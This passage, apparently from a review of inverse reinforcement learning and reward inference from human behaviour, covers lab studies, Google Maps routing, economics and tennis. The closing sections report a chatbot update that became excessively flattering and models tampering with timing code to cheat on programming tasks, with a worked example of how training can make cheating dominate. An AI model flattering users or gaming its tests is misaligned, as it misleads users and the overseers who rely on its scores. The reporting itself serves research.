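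The assistance corrected for this difference. When a player pressed a key, the program inferred where the player expected the ship to go, then chose the action that would bring the real ship closest to that position. This did not require knowing where the player wanted to land. With this help, the rate of successful landings rose significantly and the crash rate fell significantly. On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

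It's less clear that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might also know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less thought. The assistance could work in any of these cases, but explaining the physics would help only if the players had misunderstood it.

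Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference separately, with a simulated user rather than the human players. The user moved on a grid of 49 squares and consistently confused the arrow keys. A standard maximum-entropy method failed to learn the reward when it assumed the user knew the keys, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues' method had learned from other tasks. A version of Herman and colleagues' approach, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. There is evidence from people that a better account of their beliefs explains their actions and improves assistance, but the evidence that it makes inferred rewards more accurate comes only from a simulated user whose mistake was exactly the kind the method is designed to detect.

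### Foresight that varies with the situation

People may also know what each action does but fail to look far enough ahead. Suppose a shop is five steps away, each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 10. Someone who looks only three steps ahead, and doesn't know what lies beyond, expects a total of −3 and stays at home. An observer who assumes unlimited foresight will conclude that they value reaching the shop at less than 5.

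Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modify the adversarial method AIRL so that how far ahead a person plans can vary with the situation. For each participant, they learn one reward and four policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each situation, so the modeled planning can extend further ahead on an empty road than near another car, or the reverse.

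They used data from two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross several roads without being hit, and each contributed 85 to 146 attempts. In the other, from an earlier study, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake other cars. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's, on maps or traffic scenarios not used in training.

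| Model | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between attempts | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Copying the person's actions | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary with the situation, rather than only between attempts, added 3.0 percentage points in the crossing task and 4.3 on the highway. Copying still predicted people's actions better than any method that learned a reward. On the highway, a simple rule that didn't model what drivers wanted did as well as copying.

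The new method's predictions were more accurate, although it apparently learned rewards fairly similar to those of standard AIRL. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing task, at about 0.80 to 0.85, and about equally well on the highway. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the model turns rewards into actions. Some may also come from fitting the final weights directly to people's recorded actions, which is a form of copying. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the person's true reward or use it in environments with different transitions, so the study shows that the method predicts actions better but not that it infers rewards better.

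Whether the model measures foresight is also in doubt. In theory, if each policy estimated later rewards perfectly, the number of steps whose rewards it added up explicitly would not affect its average training signal. The policies differ because their estimates are imperfect. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

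The main outside check so far is a set of questionnaires. In the highway task, people with higher motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, showed a larger change in inferred depth when a car was close ahead. The correlation was 0.42 after adjusting for game scores, but the change in depth was not very consistent between training runs. The corresponding result in the crossing task was weaker and not statistically significant. More anxious people showed less variation in depth in the crossing task, but this was no longer significant after adjusting for game scores.

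### Routines instead of rewards

Some behaviour may be easier to predict without asking what the person wants. When someone waits at a crossing, most of us expect them to go when the light turns green, and we don't need to know where they are heading. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, therefore represent people's behaviour as short computer programs. Their method, ROTE, works in three steps:

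1. A language model reads a record of what someone has done and writes many Python programs that might produce the same behaviour, such as "walk clockwise around the edge".
2. ROTE gives each program a probability using Bayes' rule. A program becomes more probable when it predicts the person's actions correctly, but a wrong prediction doesn't rule it out completely. Shorter programs are preferred.
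3. ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions of the next action.

This resembles inverse planning, except that the computer infers programs instead of goals. It doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every possible goal, and once it has the programs, it can predict many steps quickly.

Ten people each acted out ten routines in a small grid world, and the researchers recorded 30 steps of each. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted people's actions significantly better than copying, asking a language model directly, or a method that inferred beliefs and goals, and on average it was about as accurate as the human predictors. It beat the human predictors on routines like "move up if possible, otherwise down", but they were much better at predicting someone who was patrolling clockwise or moving all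 the pink blocks to a corner.

Copying did worse than ROTE here, although it beat all the reward-learning methods in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that their experiment had around a hundred attempts from each person, while ROTE was given only a few steps from which to identify a routine. When data are scarce, assuming that people follow simple routines helps compensate for the missing information.

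The assumption was bound to suit this experiment because Jha and colleagues had asked the participants to follow routines, so the result doesn't show how much everyday behaviour is routine. In another test, the programs that ROTE inferred from one map also predicted behaviour on a new map better than the other methods did, but the agents in that test were themselves programs rather than people.

ROTE does not infer a reward, so the study can't show that rewards became more accurate. A robot that relied on these routines would have the same weakness as one that copies people's behavior, because it would have no estimate of what the person wants when circumstances change.

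### Rewards collected or good decisions

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward, which can be implausible when people compare short clips. Suppose someone is four steps from a destination with a reward of 50, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows them taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

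Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their model uses the regret of a clip, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one:

regret = Σ [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ].

V and Q are the values under the best policy. In the example, the two steps towards the destination have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, since the person will need four extra steps to get there. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

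Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game about a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned these rules and practised driving, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. Since the researchers had taught everyone the reward, they could check whether each model recovered it.

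The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for random guessing. Neither model predicted very well. The regret model typically gave a person's answer a probability of about 57%, and the standard model about 54%. This is partly because people could say the clips were equally good, and neither model can predict that answer better than a coin toss.

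This small difference in prediction had a larger effect on the learned rewards. Knox and colleagues divided the answers into sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set, and computed the best policy for it. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. In this task, a better model of the evaluators reduced the number of answers needed to infer a useful reward.

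Knox and colleagues gave the standard model some advantage in the comparison by collecting part of the data specifically to help it. Without that data, its policies did worse than acting at random.

One reason for this is that, under the standard model, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. Adding 2 to every step in the earlier example raises both totals from −2 to 2, so the comparison stays the same. But each step now earns 1, so the best policy is to keep driving and never arrive. (Skalse and colleagues' stronger result for pieces of trajectories relies on comparing pieces of different lengths.) The regret model avoids this problem because the constant changes which decisions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, even if people make no mistakes.

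The regret model needs more computation than the standard model because the learner has to know the values V and Q under every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate these values by working out in advance which features of the environment various policies would encounter. The regret model also requires a transition model. With the standard model, a learner can interpret a comparison by adding up the rewards in the two clips. If people are judging decisions, the learner also has to know what they think those decisions will lead to, because their comparisons, like demonstrations, then reflect both beliefs and preferences.

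### Good decisions and good luck

In the delivery game, an action always had the same result. When chance is involved, a good decision can turn out badly, and people might judge either the decision or the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes regret from a third possibility, the *change in expected return*, which is the reward collected during a clip plus the value of the final state, minus the value of the first state. The two measures are equivalent when no chance is involved, so the earlier human data can't show which one people use.

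In the café example with q = 0.1, suppose one clip shows a walker taking the short path and finding the gate closed, for a total of 5. Another shows a walker taking the long path, for a total of 8. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip because that walker made the better decision, whereas the other model predicts that they will prefer the second because it had the better outcome.

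The difference matters when deciding whether to ask people for feedback before or after they see the consequences. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly thinks the gate is closed half the time. If asked beforehand, and following the softmax rule with β = 1, they would choose the short path over the long one 27% of the time, compared with 65% for someone with correct beliefs. If asked only after seeing what happened, the mistaken evaluator would favour the short path 73% of the time when the gate was open and 5% when it was closed. This averages 66%, so hindsight almost removes the effect of the false belief. But each answer now depends on whether the gate happened to be open, so the learner needs many answers to estimate the average.

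A program could also simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator, instead of waiting for the real ones. The evaluator's answers would then depend on the simulator's transition model. If the gate were also closed half the time in that model, the average would be only 39%. Simulated hindsight would therefore help when the simulator predicts consequences better than the evaluator does.

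### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. They again used the delivery game and taught everyone the same reward, so any difference between groups would come from how people turned the reward into answers.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither number. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but the first two groups' answers fitted the corresponding model significantly better than the control group's did. The rewards learned from their answers also produced near-optimal policies more often at nearly every dataset size. Answers that fit the assumed model can therefore lead to better learned rewards. But displaying these numbers requires already having the reward, in which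 case there would be no need to learn it.

In the second, more realistic experiment, participants learned to calculate either total reward or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips without seeing any numbers. Each group, including the control group, had ten people. Training again made people's answers fit the intended model significantly better, but it improved the learned rewards only for people trained to use regret. Those trained to use total reward gave answers that fitted the standard model more closely but led to comparatively poor policies. A plausible explanation is that total rewards contain less information about which decisions are best, so following that model more closely doesn't necessarily help.

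In practice, people would have to learn the method on one task and then use it on another whose reward nobody has written down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training people on the delivery game and then asking them about a spaceship game with a different reward. Training to use total reward carried over to the new game, but training to use regret did not, even though it had led to better rewards in the delivery game. Participants trained on regret also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the calculation and a new game was too tiring.

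A simpler approach is to change only the question, for example by asking about the quality of the decisions instead of which path the person prefers. Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

People may also adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators often did this, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Such answers are a form of teaching, like making one paperclip and one staple in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, and a learner can misread them in the same way.

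## Evidence from deployed systems and field data

In most of the experiments with people, researchers set the goal, so they could check whether a method had recovered it. In ordinary life they can only check whether an inferred reward predicts what people do next, ideally after something about their situation has changed.

### Route recommendations in Google Maps

The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning outside the laboratory is route recommendation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) treats road segments as states and permitted turns as actions, which gives about 200 million states worldwide. Each segment has a reward of zero or less, so a trip accumulates penalties until it reaches the destination the user entered. The algorithm learned from 110 million routes that people took with the app's navigation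 on, and was tested on another 10 million from different days.

The reward has two parts. A neural network computes one from features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The other is a separate correction for every road link, and these corrections account for nearly all of the 360 million parameters. Training starts from a hand-tuned reward and keeps each correction near zero unless the trip data support a larger one.

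Learning a reward instead of a policy matters a great deal at this scale, because a policy stored as a table of the best turns would need a separate copy for each of about 200 million possible destinations. With a learned reward, Google can score each road segment in advance and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

The main obstacle was the inner loop of maximum-entropy IRL, which solves the planning problem again after every change to the reward. The standard calculation spreads values outwards from the destination one link at a time, so a long trip needs at least as many rounds as it has links. Barnes and colleagues reduced the work in four ways:

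- They find the best route from every segment with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for shortest paths, and start the softmax calculation from those values. This made training 16% faster.
- They apply the softmax rule only to the next few links and assume that the traveller takes the best route after that. Looking ten links ahead made training 70% faster than the full calculation.
- They merge each segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to, and split junctions that have unusually many exits. Training became 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.
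- They divide the world into regions and train a separate reward for each one in parallel.

Even so, the final training run took 1.4 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 1.4 years. Looking ten links ahead also matched slightly more routes than the full calculation. Barnes and colleagues suggest people may compare all nearby options but only roughly estimate the rest of the trip.

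The reported 16–24% improvement is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned costs to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, in a smaller test covering nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the share of exact matches in those areas.

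| Costs used to choose the route | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned correction for every link | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and link corrections | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Much of the gain came from the link corrections. The new algorithm's main contribution was to make the computation practical. It made little difference to accuracy, since the best older method with the same kind of reward matched only about 0.2 percentage points fewer routes. Barnes and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their threshold was p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

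### What a matching route shows

One of the link corrections shows how a reward can be useful without describing what people value. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned costs therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and the algorithm learned a large positive correction for it.

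This produced the right route, but drivers presumably had no special liking for that road. The map was wrong about what would happen at the gate, and the algorithm compensated by changing the reward. If Google later corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the road's reward would be too high, and the app might send people out of their way to use it.

Exact matches are also an imperfect measure of quality. Because navigation was on, many travellers were presumably following a route the app had suggested, so their behaviour partly reflects the earlier system. A single reward for a whole region also produces only one recommended route between two places, so if 60% of drivers take one road and 40% take another, it can match at most 60% of them. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, but they acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will still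 not reflect users' true preferences.

Route choice is a favourable case for reward inference. The road network is mostly known, and a turn nearly always leads where the map shows. The main uncertain consequence is travel time, and the researchers used existing predictions based on past traffic, so they didn't have to learn consequences and preferences together. Users also enter their destination, which leaves the algorithm to infer only how they trade off time, distance and other features of the route.

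Potential shaping does no harm here either, because it changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount, even after a road closes. The ambiguity would matter if the app used the reward to decide which of two cafés to recommend, because shaping could change the total reward for reaching each café by a different amount.

### Driving

Later published applications are smaller. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described Google Maps as the largest real-world application they knew of. They also discuss a study of taxi routes in Shanghai, which they think succeeded because turns have predictable results and the goal was to match recorded trips rather than predict behaviour under new conditions. In a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues trained a simpler choice model to reproduce a neural network's policy and used it to identify the preferences that policy implied.

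Controlling a car is harder than choosing its route, because the consequences of braking or changing lanes depend on what other drivers do. Rawat and Rust cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who found that rewards learned from human drivers could guide a driving policy in situations that were not in its training. But Rawat and Rust warn that a reward learned in a city may fail in the countryside if the method has not separated what drivers want from how city traffic behaves.

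Hand-written rewards can also miss what people care about. According to Rawat and Rust, racing programs that Remonda and colleagues trained to minimise lap times matched human speeds but controlled the car quite differently. However, Lu and colleagues (2023) cut safety failures by 38% compared with imitation alone by adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward for avoiding crashes and staying on the road. A learned reward may therefore be unnecessary for the parts of driving that everyone agrees on.

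### Predicting the effects of a new policy

Economists often infer preferences to predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show directly what a large cut would do.

Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, used nearly 39 million observations of Danish households keeping, buying, selling or replacing cars to estimate what different kinds of households want, then simulated the effects of other taxes. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars could raise total tax revenue, and that combining the cut with a higher fuel tax would increase car ownership and overall welfare while reducing driving and carbon emissions.

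Predicting the effect of a tax on new cars is harder than predicting the effect of a toll on the long path to the café, because the tax also changes the price of used cars, and so what owners can expect when they sell. The model therefore has to find new prices at which every used car has a buyer. Gillingham and colleagues assume that choices follow the softmax rule, that the market has settled into a steady state, and that people's preferences stay the same when the tax changes. The predicted benefits come from simulations, so they are only as reliable as these assumptions.

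A randomised experiment can test a model that was estimated without data from the treated group. Todd and Wolpin (2023) trace this method to Wise's 1985 study of a rent subsidy. Wise estimated a model of housing choices using only families without the subsidy, predicted the subsidy's effect, and compared the prediction with the choices of families who received it. Todd and Wolpin know of no other study that used this method before their own in 2006.

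*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* studied a programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' preferences about schooling and having children, using only data from before the programme began. The model's predictions tracked the programme's experimental results.

Keeping a child in school costs the family the wages the child could earn, and some children can earn more than others. A model can use this variation to predict the effect of a subsidy for school attendance before anyone has received it. If one child could earn 50 pesos a week and another 30, the difference in how often such children attend school is evidence about how a payment of 20 pesos a week would affect attendance. This assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages, and that the families don't differ in other relevant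 ways.

A successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, but it supports the reward only for similar changes. A model that correctly predicts the effect of a school subsidy could still be wrong about what parents would do if a new factory changed the jobs available to graduates.

### Readers who can always leave

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applies the adversarial method AIRL to 15 months of records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. Readers can pay for the next episode, wait until it becomes free, or stop. The state includes the text of each episode, so the rewards can depend on what happens in the story.

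The original guarantee for AIRL doesn't apply here because readers care about the action itself. Paying costs money and waiting takes time. Lee and colleagues instead fix the reward of one action, as economists do. They assume that leaving the story has a reward of zero and that nothing follows from it.

A simplified example shows how the assumption separates the pleasure of an episode from the wish to know what comes next. Suppose a reader with β = 1 and γ = 0.95 continues after every episode with probability 0.88. The log-ratio of continuing to leaving is log(0.88/0.12), or about 1.99. Leaving is worth zero, so continuing must be worth 1.99 in total. The smoothed value of reaching the next choice is −log(0.12), which is 2.12, or 2.01 after discounting. The immediate reward for reading is therefore 1.99 − 2.01 = −0.02. This reader gets almost nothing from the episode itself and continues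 because of the options that follow.

Lee and colleagues found that two groups of readers, those who mostly pay and those who mostly wait, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In their simulations, giving readers free access to weaker episodes could increase later purchases, because more readers would reach the episodes they were willing to pay for. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment.

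*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, examines what happened when a fiction platform shortened the waiting times for 10,000 series with over a million users. People read more, but the effect on sales varied. Moderate reductions could increase revenue, while drastic ones could lead people to wait instead of paying, though strong cliffhangers made this less likely. The study measures the effect of a change in consequences directly, without inferring a reward.

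A platform can use these methods to predict purchases without learning whether readers benefited from reading. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with inconsistent preferences, who may spend long sessions on a platform and get very little out of them. A platform that measures only the sessions will count them as a success. In the same model, changes to the platform can steadily increase use until people suddenly quit. In the fiction example, setting the value of leaving to zero rules out the possibility that a reader keeps reading out of habit when they would be better off leaving, and more records of the same behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

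### Known rewards and mistaken beliefs in tennis

A professional tennis player's reward is easier to guess than the player's beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that a server wants to win the current service game, and infer what the server believes about the consequences of serving to the receiver's left, right or body. Their data come from a volunteer project that records matches shot by shot. The main analysis covers ten pairings of top players, with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves each.

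Researchers estimated how likely each tennis serve was to land in and to lead to winning the point, given the score and the directions of recent serves, then calculated the best serve in every situation. Rafael Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. With the calculated strategy, he would win about 92% if Djokovic didn't adapt. Small improvements add up because a game has several points. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to winning 55% goes from winning 50% of games to winning 62%.

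Players could fall short because they plan badly or because they have mistaken beliefs. Anderson and colleagues compared models in which the server looks ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the whole game. Looking ahead to the end of the point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, more than any other model. A server with accurate beliefs who planned this far ahead would win nearly as many games as one who planned for the whole game. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that mistaken beliefs are the main problem.

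The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how much foresight the model assumes. If Nadal planned for the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, his choices would imply that he expected to win only 64% of his service games, but he won about 79%. An observer who assumes too much foresight may conclude that a player is pessimistic when he is only short-sighted.

An observer who is wrong about the reward can make a similar error. A player might vary serves to save energy, protect a sore shoulder or keep the receiver guessing in later games. In this model, all of these would look like mistaken beliefs. The finding is also in dispute. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly 500,000 serves and found that players' success rates were about equal across directions, as game theory predicts for good players. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their method, which considers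 recent serves and the whole game. They did not test the calculated strategies in real matches, and they expect receivers would eventually adapt.

### Rewards for single replies

Developers of chatbots often train a language model with a reward learned from people's comparisons of replies. In the usual setting, the state is the conversation so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to produce the next state. The transition model is therefore known exactly, and all the information about what is good has to come from the learned reward, which scores the finished reply.

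This model leaves out the reply's effects on the user. If someone asks for medical advice, the episode ends when the advice is complete, before the patient recovers or gets worse. The people who compare replies have to guess the effects, and their guesses become part of the reward.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which path to take to the café, and the evaluator wrongly thinks the gate on the short path is closed half the time. The evaluator will usually prefer a reply that recommends the long path, so the chatbot will learn to recommend it even though the short path is better. The learned reward reflects the evaluator's mistaken belief about the gate as well as their dislike of delays, so it will still favour the long path if the council later removes the gate.

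The "reward" here is therefore closer to a long-run value than to a single-step reward. This makes it convenient to use, since the chatbot doesn't need to predict what the user will do with the advice. But nobody can update the predicted consequences separately when circumstances change.

Users' ratings have the advantage of coming from the people who asked the questions, but users may still prefer a pleasant answer to a useful one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In this case, training increased a learned reward while making the product worse.

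### Agents and rewards a program can check

An agent that edits files, runs programs or uses websites faces a much richer environment. A command may delete a file the agent needs later, and a website may respond differently each time. Developers can let the agent practise in such an environment and learn the consequences of its actions by trial and error. For many programming tasks, the reward can come from automated tests of the result, so developers don't need to infer it from people.

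DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Simple rules checked the answers to mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek's researchers avoided a learned reward for these problems because the model might exploit its errors during large-scale training. They later used learned rewards to make the model more helpful and less harmful, since simple rules could not judge those qualities.

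Agents can also exploit automated checks. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that recent models had cheated on some of its programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed their programs. The models received high scores without doing what the tasks' designers wanted.

Training can make such cheating common, especially on tasks the agent can't yet solve. Suppose an agent never solves a task honestly but passes the test by cheating in 0.1% of attempts, so that only cheating earns the reward. If the reward for passing is 1 and the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour has strength λ = 0.1, the best policy cheats in about 96% of attempts. If the agent could also solve the task honestly in 20% of attempts, training would increase both kinds of success by the same factor, and the agent would cheat in only about 0.5% of attempts. Better tests and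 tasks that the agent can sometimes solve honestly both help reduce cheating.

Many useful tasks have no such test. A program can check that the dates of a planned holiday fit together, but not whether the traveller will enjoy it. An agent that plans the holiday has to learn which bookings are possible, how a delayed flight would affect the rest of the trip, and whether the traveller would rather save money or avoid getting up at four in the morning.

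In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A shortage of reliable rewards for open-ended tasks would help explain this gap, but these tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing information that people have never written down.
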